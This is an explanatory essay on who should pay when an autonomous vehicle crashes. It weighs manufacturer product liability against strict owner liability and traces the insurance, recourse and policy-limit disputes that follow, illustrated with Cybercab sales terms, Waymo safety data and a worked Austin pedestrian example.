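# Who should pay when an autonomous vehicle crashes: manufacturer liability, owner liability and the litigation each produces

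## How the law assigns the cost of a car crash

An autonomous vehicle performs the whole driving task itself, without human supervision, in at least some conditions. When one injures a pedestrian or wrecks another car, the victim, the manufacturer or the owner may bear the cost. In the United States, the victim's main option today is a claim against the manufacturer under the rules on defective products. Some writers think the owner should pay instead once these cars become very reliable. Critics expect that change to cause disputes among owners, insurers and manufacturers that delay victims' compensation. Both sides start from the law on crashes in which a person is driving.

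Most of the law that assigns the cost of a car crash is state law. In a 2016 policy, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that regulates vehicle safety, left the states to decide who pays when an automated vehicle crashes. The details therefore differ from state to state, but the basic rules are much the same.

### The claim against a careless driver

If a driver looks down at a phone, runs a red light and breaks a cyclist's leg, the cyclist will sue for negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. To win, the cyclist must show that the driver owed a duty of care and fell short of it, that the leg would not have broken otherwise, that an injury of this general sort was foreseeable, and that the cyclist suffered a loss. The two sides rarely dispute the duty, since drivers owe it to everyone on or near the road.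 They argue about what the driver did, what harm followed and how much money should compensate for it. The driver may also argue that the cyclist was careless, which in most states reduces the award if proved.

Drivers seldom pay for a crash themselves. The driver's liability insurer investigates the claim, negotiates, hires a defense lawyer if the injured person sues, and pays up to the policy limit. More than a century of court decisions has made routine claims fairly predictable, so insurers and high-volume law firms settle most small ones without a trial. About a dozen states run "no-fault" systems, in which injured people first collect their medical costs from their own insurer and can sue the at-fault driver only over serious injuries.

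When no human is driving, there is no driver whose carelessness the victim of a crash can prove. In the law-review comment *The Road to Autonomy*, Sellwood (2017) attributed the lack of any settled standard for these crashes to this problem, and proposed treating the vehicle as a legal person, much like a corporation, and holding the vehicle itself liable.

Victims of autonomous vehicle crashes can still bring negligence claims. If a human in another car caused the collision, the victim can sue that driver as before. A victim can also sue the company behind the software. A motorcyclist named Nilsson sued General Motors after a Chevrolet Bolt in self-driving mode moved into his lane and knocked him down. He argued, much as he would have against a human driver, that the car had a duty to follow traffic laws and breached it. The two sides settled, so no court ruled on the argument.

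### Two meanings of "strict"

Strict liability is liability that does not depend on proof of carelessness. People use the phrase in two quite different ways in the debate over autonomous vehicles, and conflating them causes much confusion.

The first job is in product liability, which is a manufacturer's or seller's liability for harm caused by a defective product. In most states the victim need not show that the manufacturer was careless, but must still prove a defect. US law recognizes three kinds:

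- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own design, such as a brake line that a worker fitted badly. The manufacturer is liable even if its quality control was excellent.
- A design defect is a fault in the plan, so every unit has it. Some courts ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Most states mainly weigh risks against benefits, and commonly ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger.
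- A warning defect is a failure to give instructions or warnings about foreseeable risks, where that failure leaves the product unreasonably dangerous.

Liability is fully strict only for manufacturing defects. Deciding whether a company should have chosen a safer design or warned its customers comes close to deciding whether it took reasonable care. Every copy of a given software version is normally identical, so when a car misjudges a left turn, the error usually comes from its design. The victim will therefore usually have to challenge the design, which takes engineering evidence.

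Strict owner liability makes the owner pay for harm the vehicle causes, whether or not the owner was careless or the vehicle was defective. The victim therefore does not have to prove a defect.

A strictly liable owner is responsible for many more crashes than a strictly liable manufacturer, because the manufacturer is liable only when the car has a defect. If an autonomous car slides on black ice into a parked van, and no available design would have done better, the car has no defect and the manufacturer owes nothing. A strictly liable owner still pays for the van. If the car hit the van because of a plain coding error, the manufacturer is liable if the van's owner can prove the error. A strictly liable car owner is also liable, even without that proof, and the owner or the owner's insurer may then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

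### When owners already pay for someone else's driving

American courts have mostly declined to make people pay for a crash just because they own the car. Sellwood cites a survey of the early case law that Richard Nixon, the future president, published in 1936 as a law student. Courts of the period refused to class the automobile as a dangerous instrumentality, which would have made owners liable for the harm it caused. They held some owners liable on a more conventional ground, now known as negligent entrustment. Under this rule, an owner who knowingly lets someone too young, inexperienced or reckless drive the car can be liable for the result, because the owner was at fault in choosing that driver.

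A minority of states go further with permissive-use statutes, which make an owner who lets someone use the car liable for that person's negligence, even if lending it was sensible. New York and California have such laws, though California caps the amount. Florida's courts created a similar rule by classifying cars as dangerous instrumentalities, which other courts had declined to do. Congress limited all of these rules in 2005 with the Graves Amendment, which protects companies that rent or lease out vehicles unless they were negligent themselves.

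Employer liability is the third route. A delivery company pays for a crash that its driver negligently causes on the job, even if the driver owns the van. This liability doesn't depend on ownership, but it is how many businesses that own vehicles come to pay for crashes.

All of these routes to liability depend on a human who drove badly or whom the owner should not have trusted with the car. A permissive-use statute makes the owner liable for a driver's negligence, so it may not make the owner liable if no one was driving. A court could perhaps treat the software as the driver. NHTSA did this for the purpose of federal safety standards in February 2016, when it accepted Google's self-driving system as the "driver" of the company's cars. But in a policy later that year, the agency warned that naming the driver does not necessarily determine who is liable.

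Strict owner liability would therefore be a new rule in most of the country, and a bigger change than its resemblance to permissive-use law suggests. Under either regime, owners would remain liable for their own carelessness, such as running the car on bald tires or ignoring a safety-critical software update.

### Insurance, and getting the money back

Nearly every state requires vehicle owners to carry insurance; New Hampshire is the exception usually cited. The minimums are low compared with the cost of a serious injury. Texas, for instance, has long required $30,000 of coverage for one injured person and $60,000 for everyone injured in one crash.

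A liability policy pays what the insured person legally owes, so changing who is liable also changes whose insurance the victim can reach. If the owner of an autonomous vehicle was not negligent, and no law makes owners strictly liable, the owner may owe the victim nothing, and then the owner's liability insurer may owe nothing either. The victim is left with a product liability claim against the manufacturer, however good the owner's policy is.

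Someone who has paid a crash victim, usually an insurer, can often bring a recourse claim to recover the money from another responsible party. Suppose an insurer pays a pedestrian $200,000 on a car owner's behalf, and the evidence then points to a defect in the car's braking system. The insurer takes over whatever rights the owner had against the manufacturer. If a court assigns 70 percent of the responsibility to the manufacturer, the insurer can hope to recover $140,000, less what it spent on lawyers and engineers.

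An insurer that sues a manufacturer in the owner's place faces the same defenses the owner would. If the owner ignored a recall notice, for example, the manufacturer can use that against the insurer. Insurers seldom have reason to bring such claims over ordinary cars, because most crashes result from driver error. When software does the driving, almost any crash in which the car behaved badly raises the question of whether it was defective.

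### Driver assistance is a different case

The earlier points about the missing driver apply only when the car is driving itself. With driver assistance, the car steers and brakes, but a human must supervise and remains the driver. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts automation into levels from 0 to 5, and driver assistance goes no higher than Level 2. At Level 3, the car drives itself in limited conditions but may prompt the human to take over. Mercedes-Benz has sold a Level 3 system for slow highway traffic. A Level 4 vehicle needs no human backup within set areas or conditions, and a Level 5 vehicle could drive anywhere a person can.

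Product names don't reliably indicate these levels. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 system, while Waymo runs Level 4 cars with no human driver inside mapped areas, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026). The 95% in the title is an estimate by one full-time Uber driver, who lets the system do nearly all the driving. The person behind the wheel of a Level 2 car is legally responsible however much of the driving the software does, and in California may not even send a text message. The victim of a crash in such a car can therefore still sue the driver.

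Writers on liability have confused driver assistance with self-driving since early on. Sellwood describes a May 2016 Tesla crash as the first death in a self-driving vehicle, but the car was using Autopilot, a driver-assistance feature. Tesla argued that the driver should have taken control, and federal investigators found no defect in Autopilot's design or performance. The crash is evidence of how the law treats a driver who fails to supervise the car, but it provides little evidence of how the law would treat a car that nobody supervises.

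### What a private buyer can get in late 2026

Many autonomous vehicles belong to fleets. A fleet operator runs the vehicles as a service, often owns them, and sometimes also builds the driving system. When one company does all three, moving liability from the manufacturer to the owner mostly changes the legal grounds on which that company pays. The choice matters far more when a household owns the car and another company wrote the software.

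Driverless cars for households are only now arriving. On November 13, 2026, Tesla invited selected customers to buy its Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, for personal use. Tesla's head of AI said it would drive unsupervised wherever the company's robotaxis do, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Invites Select Customers to Buy Cybercab for Personal Use* (2026). The robotaxis do so in parts of eight cities in Texas and Florida, according to Potter's *Tesla Cybercab Orders Open At $29,990. Subscription Is Mandatory*, and Tesla can redraw the zones. Buyers pay a non-refundable $1,000 deposit, and the first deliveries are due in Austin in December 2026.

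*Tesla's Cybercab* (Muller, 2026) describes initial sales agreements that give buyers only limited ownership rights. On top of the $29,990 price, owners must pay $299 a month for a subscription that covers autonomous driving and routine maintenance, including tires. They cannot sell the car without Tesla's permission and face a penalty of at least $50,000 if they do. Tesla can also disable the car remotely. Owners generally cannot lend it unless they ride along, and they need Tesla's authorization to earn money with it. Car owners today typically become liable by lending a car to the wrong person or neglecting its upkeep, and this contract leaves a Cybercab owner little room to do either.

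Private sales may also stay small for some time. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, expects the company to own most Cybercabs and use them for ride-hailing, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Aiming Sell Cybercab Robotaxis by End of Year Despite Federal Probe* (2026). NHTSA is investigating how Tesla certified a car without manual controls under federal standards that typically require them. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, reported that Tesla is aiming to bring unsupervised driving to cars people already own in the second quarter of 2027, but only if those cars join its robotaxi fleet. A smaller company, Tensor, was planning to deliver a Level 4 car to private owners during 2026, according to Darth Sahara (2026), in *Tensor показала личный автомобиль с автопилотом четвёртого уровня*. Owners could also drive it themselves, so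 after a crash the parties could dispute whether the owner or the car was driving.

Tesla requires Cybercab owners to buy their own insurance, though its software does all the driving. Muller found it unclear which insurers would cover them, or how Tesla and the owner would divide liability after a crash. One insurer, Roamly, announced a policy for the Cybercab on November 18. The policy is in a separate category from Roamly's ordinary personal car insurance and is linked to the car's data feed. *Roamly Targets Tesla* (Scott, 2026) follows the company's announcement closely and gives neither a price nor a coverage limit. It also leaves open what the policy would pay a victim if the owner owes no damages because the owner wasn't driving.

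## The argument that reliable cars should make their owners liable

Strict owner liability would settle the question that insurance for the Cybercab leaves open, because the owner would owe the victim damages even though nobody was driving, and the owner's insurer would then have something to pay. Supporters can compare an autonomous car to a dog, which acts on its own but belongs to somebody. They can also argue that once these cars hardly ever crash, the manufacturer has done what anyone could reasonably ask, and the people who choose to own them should pay for the few crashes that remain.

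### The car as a dog

In *Sit, Stay, Drive*, Duffy and Hopkins (2013) compared self-driving cars to dogs. They started from the fact that these cars have no driver, and found that the law on computers didn't help either, because it makes the operator responsible. They thought an old liability regime would be enough, whereas scholars of torts (the law on compensating people for wrongful harm), according to Keating in *Pouring New Wine into Old Skins*, take it as axiomatic that self-driving cars need a revolutionary new one.

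Dogs and cars are both chattels, the legal term for movable property. Most chattels do nothing unless someone uses them, but a dog can injure a stranger while its owner is asleep. Under the older "one-bite" rule, the owner pays only if they knew or should have known that the dog was dangerous, and a previous bite is the usual evidence. Many states have since made owners strictly liable by statute. In California, an owner pays for a bite in a public place even if the dog had never shown aggression.

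The injury law firm William Mattar quotes the core of the argument on its blog. Duffy and Hopkins argued that the development of dog law shows strict liability works for creatures that can act without their owners' control, and thought it would work equally well for autonomous cars. They added that dogs and cars both exist to serve people, dogs as companions or as helpers to disabled people and the police, and cars as transport. They expected the rule to assign liability fairly without slowing the adoption of a technology they admired.

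The point about service is weak. The law firm asks whether a product's service to its owner should make the owner strictly liable, given that many products serve people. A tenant whose dishwasher floods the apartment below is generally liable only for carelessness, even though the dishwasher is useful. The comparison with dogs does capture the victim's position. Someone with a dog bite can usually find the owner and, in a strict liability state, doesn't have to explain why the dog bit. Under strict owner liability, a pedestrian hit by an autonomous car would have the same advantage.

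The comparison with dog owners fails because dogs and autonomous cars differ in who shapes their behavior. A dog's owner can train it, leash it or keep it indoors, and so is usually the person best able to prevent a bite. No one designed the dog's instincts, and a breeder cannot change the behavior of all the dogs it has sold. The company that programmed an autonomous car can change its behavior overnight and may hold data on every car in the fleet.

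Under the one-bite rule, an owner learns from a dog's first bite that the dog may be dangerous. But when one car misjudges a left turn, every other car with the same software may make the same mistake in the same situation, and the manufacturer will probably know about it before the other owners do. If knowing about a danger is a reason to pay for the harm, that reason applies mostly to the manufacturer.

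### The argument from reliability

In *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law*, McLachlan, Neil and colleagues (2021) describe a different argument for owner liability, which they connect with the idea of "product infallibility". They write that some people think much better reliability and safety would justify moving all liability from the manufacturer to the owner, through strict liability. They reject this transfer, largely because they expect it to produce more litigation.

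They don't name the people who hold it. Their footnote gives pages 473–474 of another work, but the cross-reference leads to an unrelated note. The page numbers would fit the article by Duffy and Hopkins, which starts on page 453 of its volume. That is too little to credit them with the argument, especially since their abstract lists safety as a benefit of the cars and rests the case for charging owners on the law of dogs. The reliability argument therefore has no confirmed author, and the version below is a reconstruction:

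1. Autonomous cars will become so reliable that they seldom crash.
2. The crashes that remain will be ones that the manufacturer could not reasonably have prevented.
3. A manufacturer should not pay for crashes that it could not reasonably have prevented.
4. The victims of those crashes should still receive compensation.
5. The owner is the right person to provide it, because the owner chose to put the car on the road and can insure it.

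The conclusion is that the owner should be strictly liable and the manufacturer should not be liable at all. A legislature could make either change without the other. Premises 1 to 3 support ending the manufacturer's liability, and premises 4 and 5 support making the owner strictly liable.

### How safe the cars are now

Good evidence, most of it from Waymo, supports the claim that crashes will become rare. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026), Fortune reported the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which found that Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had over the same distance.

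A figure like this depends on which human drivers the cars are compared with. In earlier published comparisons, Waymo built its human benchmark from crash records for the areas where it operates and adjusted for crashes not reported to the police. Such a benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. It measures the improvement over the people actually on the road, which is the right comparison for public safety, but it doesn't show how the cars compare with a sober, attentive driver.

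Waymo also produced the analysis itself, and it covers a fleet that Waymo maintains and sends only where it has decided the cars can drive safely. A privately owned car with a dirty sensor and a missed service might do worse. And 270 million miles is still too short a distance for a firm comparison of fatal crashes. A little over one person dies for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, so average human driving over the same distance would produce only about three deaths.

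Cars with a low crash rate can still have defects. Waymo's fleet has the best published safety record, but Fortune reported that California barred its driverless cars from freeways in November 2026, after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that no collisions or injuries resulted, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. US manufacturers must recall vehicles that have a safety defect or break a federal safety standard. By the end of the month Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

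The 82% figure covers every injury crash involving a Waymo car, whoever caused it, and this is its biggest limitation for deciding liability. It includes crashes where a human driver rear-ends a Waymo at a red light, for which the manufacturer might owe nothing, as well as crashes where a Waymo turns across a motorcyclist's path, for which the manufacturer might owe all the damages.

### What causes the crashes that remain

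An example with invented numbers shows how much the causes of crashes matter. Suppose human drivers have 1,000 crashes over some distance, and 5%, or 50, come from faults in the vehicle, such as failing brakes. That share is probably high, since NHTSA attributed 94% of crashes to human choice or error (a figure cited by Sellwood). Suppose autonomous cars have 200 crashes over the same distance, and 60%, or 120, come from the driving system.

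| | Human drivers | Autonomous cars |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 1,000 | 200 |
| Share from the vehicle or its driving system | 5% | 60% |
| Crashes from the vehicle or its driving system | 50 | 120 |
| Crashes from other causes | 950 | 80 |

Total crashes fall by 80%, yet the crashes that trace back to the manufacturer's product more than double. This can happen without the cars getting any worse, because a mistake such as misjudging a gap in traffic is the driver's fault when a person makes it but a product failure when software does. Automation removes most of these mistakes, but the rest now count against the manufacturer.

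The result depends on the numbers. Let *v* be the share of human-driven crashes that come from vehicle faults, *r* the proportion by which automation cuts crashes, and *s* the share of the remaining crashes that come from the driving system. The manufacturer's crashes increase whenever

(1 − *r*) × *s* > *v*.

With *v* at 5% and *s* at 60%, automation would have to prevent about 92% of all crashes before the manufacturer's number fell below the original 50. If Waymo's 82% reduction replaces the invented 80%, the manufacturer's number rises when the driving system causes more than about 28% of the remaining crashes. The published 82% does not indicate whether the real share is above or below 28%.

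In *Automated Driving & Product Liability*, Walker Smith expected the industry to bear a larger share of a smaller total of crash costs. In the illustration, the share rises from 5% to 60%, enough to increase the amount the manufacturer pays even though total costs fall. If that share rose less or crashes fell more steeply, the manufacturer could pay less overall even as its percentage rose.

The manufacturer would not be legally responsible for all of the 120 crashes, because some would come from situations that no available software could have handled. Even if a third were like that, 80 would be left, which is still more than 50. To support premise 2, almost all of the 120 would have to be unpreventable, and a low crash rate is not evidence of that.

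Some errors in driving software look preventable. McLachlan and colleagues tested three cars with driver assistance on roads around London. One, a BMW, read the same 30 mph sign as 80 mph each time it passed. They concluded that the camera's reading was overriding the correct limit in the car's map data. A human was supervising, so the mistake only put a wrong number on the display. A self-driving car might have acted on that number, and checking the camera's reading against the map might have prevented this. The owner could do little about such a fault, but the manufacturer could correct it in every car it had sold.

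Courts would ask a similar question when deciding whether the design was defective. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) notes that in most states the alternative design must be substantially safer without comparable sacrifices in price or performance. Because the court compares the car with a better car, a manufacturer whose cars crash 82% less often than human drivers can still lose that comparison if a competitor's system or its own next software version would have seen the cyclist.

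This is a problem for the whole argument. Premise 3 largely describes existing law, under which the manufacturer already owes nothing for a crash like the one on black ice. Releasing manufacturers of reliable cars from liability would matter mainly in cases where the victim could prove a defect, and premise 3 gives no reason to release them in those cases. Some scholars reject the premise anyway. Weil and colleagues report that Vladeck would make manufacturers strictly liable even if their cars prove substantially safer than human drivers.

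Supporters of a release can reasonably reply that lawsuits are expensive even for a defendant who wins. A manufacturer may have to produce source code, hire experts and persuade a jury that knows how the crash happened and may find the alternative design obvious in hindsight. Marchant and Lindor (2012) thought liability would remain an important and potentially limiting consideration even if autonomous vehicles made accidents rarer or less severe. But cheaper procedures or a clearer test for defects would also reduce these costs, while keeping manufacturers responsible for real defects.

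### Whether the owner is the right person to pay

Most people would accept that victims of unpreventable crashes should be compensated, but that doesn't mean the owner must pay. The victim's own insurance could pay, as it already does for medical costs in no-fault states, or a public fund could. Premise 5 therefore needs a reason why the owner should pay instead.

Sellwood doubted that a car's reliability is a reason to make its owner liable. She assumed a Level 5 car with no defects, in which every occupant is only a passenger. The case for owner liability is strongest under that assumption, because without a defect the victim has little claim on the manufacturer. She still rejected owner liability, arguing that owners have no control over the driving and that the extra burden would put buyers off.

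She argues that strict liability usually falls on someone who has control, as an employer has over an employee or a pet owner over a pet. An autonomous car's owner does not control how it brakes or steers, so making the owner pay cannot deter bad driving or produce more vigilance. Gurney, in a 2013 article that McLachlan and colleagues summarize, also considered what the occupant could have done. He would make the manufacturer automatically liable if the occupant was disabled, and at least partly liable if the occupant was distracted and relying on the system. An occupant who appeared attentive would be solely liable. In a car with no steering wheel or pedals, however, even an attentive occupant cannot take over the driving.

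Supporters of owner liability can answer that the law doesn't require that kind of control. A delivery company pays when its driver runs a red light, even if no manager was in the van. Sellwood herself noted that an autonomous vehicle is essentially like a chauffeur, and that classifying the vehicle as an employee could make its owner liable. The company is a plausible defendant because it chose the driver, sent the van out and profits from the trip. A car owner likewise picks the model, decides how far and how often it travels, and benefits from the trips. If insurers charged more for software that crashes more, owners would have a reason to buy the safer model and skip unnecessary trips. How strong that incentive is compared with the manufacturer's is a question for the economic theory of liability.

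The reply is more convincing for some owners than for others. A fleet operator can compare the crash records of rival systems, negotiate with suppliers and take its cars off the road in a storm. A household has much less information, and a Cybercab buyer also accepts Tesla's choice of where the car may drive. An employer can retrain a bad driver, but a Cybercab owner who notices that the car brakes late for cyclists can only report the problem or leave the car in the garage.

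Owners also maintain their cars, and poor maintenance can cause crashes. Nevada Lawyer (2023) raises the case of an owner who neglected a software update. According to Weil and colleagues, the law firm Jones Day expects manufacturers to cite an owner's failure to accept an update as one of their defenses. But negligence law already covers careless owners, and Sellwood would keep it for those who modify the car or try to override the system. Strict liability would also make owners pay when they did everything right, and poor maintenance cannot justify that. This argument is also weak for Cybercab owners in particular, since their mandatory subscription covers routine maintenance.

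Probably the most practical reason for making owners liable is that they can buy insurance, and car insurers already have the staff and procedures to pay routine claims. This means the owner's insurer could pay the victim, but not that the owner should bear the cost in the end. Manufacturers could also buy insurance, and Weil and colleagues think manufacturers are better placed than individual drivers to carry the risk without it.

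### Whether owner liability would deter buyers

Sellwood worries that strict liability could make autonomous cars too expensive to own. Fewer people would then buy them, more would go on driving themselves, and some of the lives the cars could have saved would be lost. She cites a 2013 projection by the Eno Center for Transportation, a research organization, that 9,600 fewer people would die each year if half of US vehicles were autonomous.

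Her example of a product that failed on cost is the Segway, a self-balancing scooter. Its inventor expected to sell 10,000 a week by the end of 2002, but the company sold about 30,000 over the next six years. The example shows that a high price can make a new form of transport fail. It is little evidence about liability, because potential buyers objected to paying up to $4,950 for something that replaced walking.

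Owners of ordinary cars already pay for liability insurance, so a fair test compares the premium on an autonomous car with the premium on a car they would otherwise drive themselves. Sellwood cites an estimate by the accounting firm KPMG that the average cost of an accident could rise about 2.5 times by 2040, from almost $14,000 to roughly $35,000, because autonomous cars contain expensive equipment. If crashes also fell by 80%, the expected cost for a car driven the same distance would be 0.2 × 2.5, or half of what it was. KPMG's figure covers more than injuries to other people, so this is only a rough guide to a liability premium. But it suggests that strict liability could cover more kinds of crash and still cost an owner less than ordinary car insurance does today.

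Lower manufacturer liability might also make the car cheaper. Suppose crashes cost an average of $600 per car per year. A manufacturer that has to pay this will try to recover it from customers. If the law moves the cost to owners, an insurer will charge them $600 plus its own expenses, and the manufacturer can cut $50 a month from the price of a subscription. An owner who gets the whole cut is only slightly worse off.

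No law would require the manufacturer to pass the saving on. A company with few rivals might keep much of it, and in late 2026 a household looking for a car with no steering wheel has very little choice. Weil and colleagues say that the division of liability costs between companies and customers depends on how strongly supply and demand respond to price. Owner liability also has the disadvantage of adding the insurer's expenses if manufacturers can carry the same risk for less. Sellwood's prediction that the burden would discourage the average buyer is therefore plausible for the first few models on sale, but less convincing in a market where several manufacturers compete.

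### Easier rules for safer cars

A legislature could reward safe manufacturers without making owners liable. Weil and colleagues, who include staff of the Institute for Law & AI and of a Japanese insurer, suggest easing liability rules for technologies that are demonstrably safer, such as future autonomous vehicles, and tightening them for other kinds of AI. Like proponents of the reliability argument, they treat a good safety record as a reason for lighter liability.

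It differs on who should pay instead, predicting that liability for crashes will move from drivers to manufacturers and that demand for car insurance will fall as a result. It calls making the owner of a fully autonomous vehicle responsible "problematic", unless the owner agreed to assume the risk when buying it.

The legal scholar Mark Geistfeld has proposed protecting manufacturers from design-defect claims during the transition to autonomous cars, on two conditions. Testing before sale would have to show that the vehicle was at least twice as safe as a conventional one, for example by having half as many crashes, and the manufacturer would have to warn consumers about the remaining risks. A car that matched Waymo's 82% reduction in crashes when tested before sale would easily meet the safety threshold. Manufacturers could still be sued over manufacturing defects, such as a badly fitted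 sensor.

Geistfeld's threshold is clearer than a general appeal to reliability, and it gives a manufacturer a target to reach before sale. But like that appeal, it doesn't account for what causes individual crashes. A car could be twice as safe on average and still be poor at detecting cyclists at night. Once the car had passed the test, the manufacturer would no longer face design claims from those cyclists. It would still have other reasons to fix the problem, including its reputation and the threat of a recall, but it would lose one of the main financial ones.

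Under Geistfeld's protection alone, the cyclist could not recover damages from a careful owner, or from the manufacturer if the fault lay in the design. Strict owner liability would make the owner pay in such cases, which is the best argument for combining it with lighter rules for manufacturers.

An agreement at purchase would not close this gap by itself. A buyer can accept risks to their own safety, but their contract with the manufacturer cannot take away the rights of a cyclist who never signed it. The manufacturer could instead have the buyer promise to reimburse it for whatever it pays to other people. But the cyclist would still have to prove a defect, and the buyer might have to pay for a fault in the manufacturer's own software.

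## How one crash becomes several disputes

Strict owner liability would give the victim someone to claim from, but McLachlan and colleagues expect it to lead to more lawsuits. The owner would have to fight the insurer, and then one or both would have to fight the manufacturer whenever a malfunction in the driving system might have caused the crash. They think this would raise overall costs and could leave victims waiting many years for their money.

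The objection takes up two sentences in a paper that is mostly about whether cars can follow British road rules. The paper gives no estimate of how many disputes there would be, what they would cost or how long they would last. The prediction is plausible, because all of these disputes already happen with ordinary cars. How much the disputes would matter depends on how often each kind arises, and on whether it delays the victim's payment or only moves money between companies afterwards.

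### A pedestrian's claim and what can follow

Suppose a household in Austin owns a two-seat car with no steering wheel, sold on terms like the Cybercab's. The car turns right and hits a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Her medical bills, lost wages and pain come to $500,000. The owner, who was riding in the car, breaks his wrist. His policy pays up to $300,000 for one injured person. An update that improved pedestrian detection had been available for nine days, but the car had not installed it. Suppose also that state law makes the owner strictly liable and leaves the manufacturer's product liability in place.

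| Dispute | Who claims from whom | What they argue about | What can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's claim | The pedestrian from the owner, whose insurer runs the defense | Whether the car caused the injury, what the injury is worth, whether she was careless too | A settlement that the insurer can pay |
| Coverage dispute | The owner from the insurer | Whether the policy applies, and how much it pays | Clear policy wording, or a court ruling on coverage |
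| Recourse claim | The insurer from the manufacturer | Whether a defect caused the crash, and what share the manufacturer owes | A sum too small to pursue, or an agreement between the companies |
| Supplier claim | The manufacturer from the maker of a part | Whether the part failed or the manufacturer used it wrongly | A supply contract that fixes who pays |

Because the claim is $500,000 and the policy covers only $300,000, the pedestrian's lawyer would probably sue the manufacturer as well as the owner. This might avoid a separate recourse case, because the insurer and the manufacturer could argue about their shares of the damages within her lawsuit. It would also make part of her compensation depend on whether the software was defective, which is the hardest question in the case.

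If the insurer pays her $300,000 first and pursues the manufacturer later, its recourse claim can last for years without delaying her payment. Some countries require this sequence by statute. McLachlan and colleagues' warning about delay is therefore more convincing for disputes before the payment than for those after it.

### The owner against the insurer

A coverage dispute can delay the pedestrian's payment. An insurer that doubts the policy applies usually defends the owner but reserves the right to refuse payment later, and it may ask a court to decide the question. Until that question is resolved, neither side knows whether $300,000 is available for a settlement.

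Strict owner liability would remove one possible dispute, over whether the owner's insurance covers the crash. Common US auto policies cover damages that the owner is legally responsible for because of owning, maintaining or using a car. That wording doesn't require carelessness, so it should cover a strictly liable owner even if no one was in the car.

The missed update looks riskier for the owner. *Self-Driving Vehicles*, a report the consumer group Consumer Watchdog published before anyone sold driverless cars to households, raised this problem and warned that even knocking a sensor in the driveway could be deadly. It noted that no one had suggested manufacturers would accept liability for a crash resulting from an owner's poor maintenance.

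The fear is more justified for the manufacturer than for the insurer. People buy liability insurance to cover their own carelessness, and an owner who forgets an update is much like one who forgets to check the tires. Long-standing standard policies don't mention software updates, so the insurer would probably have to pay even if the owner had ignored nine days of reminders. An insurer could add an exclusion to policies for autonomous vehicles. The parties would then argue about whether the owner knew of the update, whether the car could have installed it on its own, and whether it would have prevented the crash.

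The car can prevent some of these disputes. When McLachlan and colleagues put frost, snow and other obstructions over the sensors of cars with driver assistance, several of the systems detected the problem and would not engage. Disconnecting a sensor or camera cable produced the right fault code and, in most cases, shut the feature down completely. But none of the cars detected snow on the roof or blocked headlights. If a driverless car will not move with a blocked camera, its owner has fewer chances to be careless. Potter reports that Tesla can suspend autonomous driving if a Cybercab owner breaks the subscription agreement. A company with that power could also keep a car parked until the car had installed a critical update.

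Modifications give the insurer a stronger case. If the owner converted an ordinary car with a self-driving kit without telling the insurer, the insurer could argue that it had agreed to cover a different car and try to void the policy from the start.

Buchanan and Myers (2023), two insurance lawyers, point out that such kits might also fall outside the part of the policy that pays for the owner's own car. The American Association of Insurance Services publishes a standard form that excludes electronic equipment for audio, visual or data signals unless it is permanently installed. Buchanan and Myers think the exclusion was aimed at car stereos and police scanners. Factory-fitted sensors would probably count as permanently installed, but a removable kit might not. Optional cover for electronics would not help, because it excludes anything essential to the car's normal operation.

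The owner of a converted car could therefore find that neither policy pays for a broken sensor. One manufacturer said it had cut the cost of its sensor from $75,000 to $7,500, which is still a lot for a household. This gap in coverage wouldn't affect the pedestrian's claim, but it could cause another dispute between the owner and the insurer over the same crash.

The owner of a car with no steering wheel is more likely to misuse it by sending it on the wrong kind of trip than by driving it badly. Personal car policies commonly exclude carrying passengers for a fare. If the car hit the pedestrian on its way to a paying customer, the insurer could refuse the claim, and the parties might argue about whether an empty car between two fares was in commercial use. Insurers and drivers had a similar argument in Uber's early years over drivers who had switched on the app but not yet accepted a ride.

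Tesla's contract also restricts paid rides and lending, and Muller asks whether an owner may send a Cybercab to pick up a spouse or teenager. Breaking Tesla's rules does not by itself breach an insurance policy. But insurers could copy those rules into policies for these cars, and an owner could then lose cover by sending the car on an errand Tesla had not approved.

### Damages above the policy limit

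The owner can face a large bill even if the insurer accepts the claim. In the example, he owes the pedestrian $500,000 and the insurer pays $300,000, so he must pay the remaining $200,000. With only the $30,000 minimum coverage that Texas has long required, he would have to pay $470,000. Under current law, a careful owner who was not driving would often owe nothing.

Many owners would be judgment-proof, meaning they have too little money or insurance to pay such a sum. Texas law makes this more likely, because the winner of an ordinary damages award there generally cannot take the debtor's home or current wages. The pedestrian would then have to seek the balance from the manufacturer and prove a defect after all.

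The owner and the insurer can also end up in a dispute over the policy limit. Suppose the pedestrian offers to settle for $300,000, but the insurer refuses because it hopes the manufacturer will contribute. A jury then awards her $500,000. In a 1929 case involving the Stowers furniture company, a Texas court held that an insurer that unreasonably rejects an offer within the limit can owe the whole award. Under that rule, the owner could sue the insurer for the remaining $200,000 or transfer that right to the pedestrian. The chance of recovering money from the manufacturer can therefore delay a settlement and lead to another lawsuit.

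Higher compulsory limits would reduce the problem. PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026) reports that 38 US states set rules on liability cover for these vehicles. The required minimum is $750,000 in Arkansas, at the low end, and $5 million in California, at the high end. With either minimum, the insurer could pay the pedestrian in full. But California's rule applies to companies that test or deploy the vehicles, so a household may not have to buy the same cover. A 2017 Texas law on automated vehicles required only as much cover as an ordinary car must carry.

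### The owner's own injuries

The owner's liability policy pays other people, so it will not pay for his wrist. He may have health insurance or a few thousand dollars of medical coverage on the car. To recover more, he needs a claim against the manufacturer, and a rule about his liability to the pedestrian does not help him with that claim.

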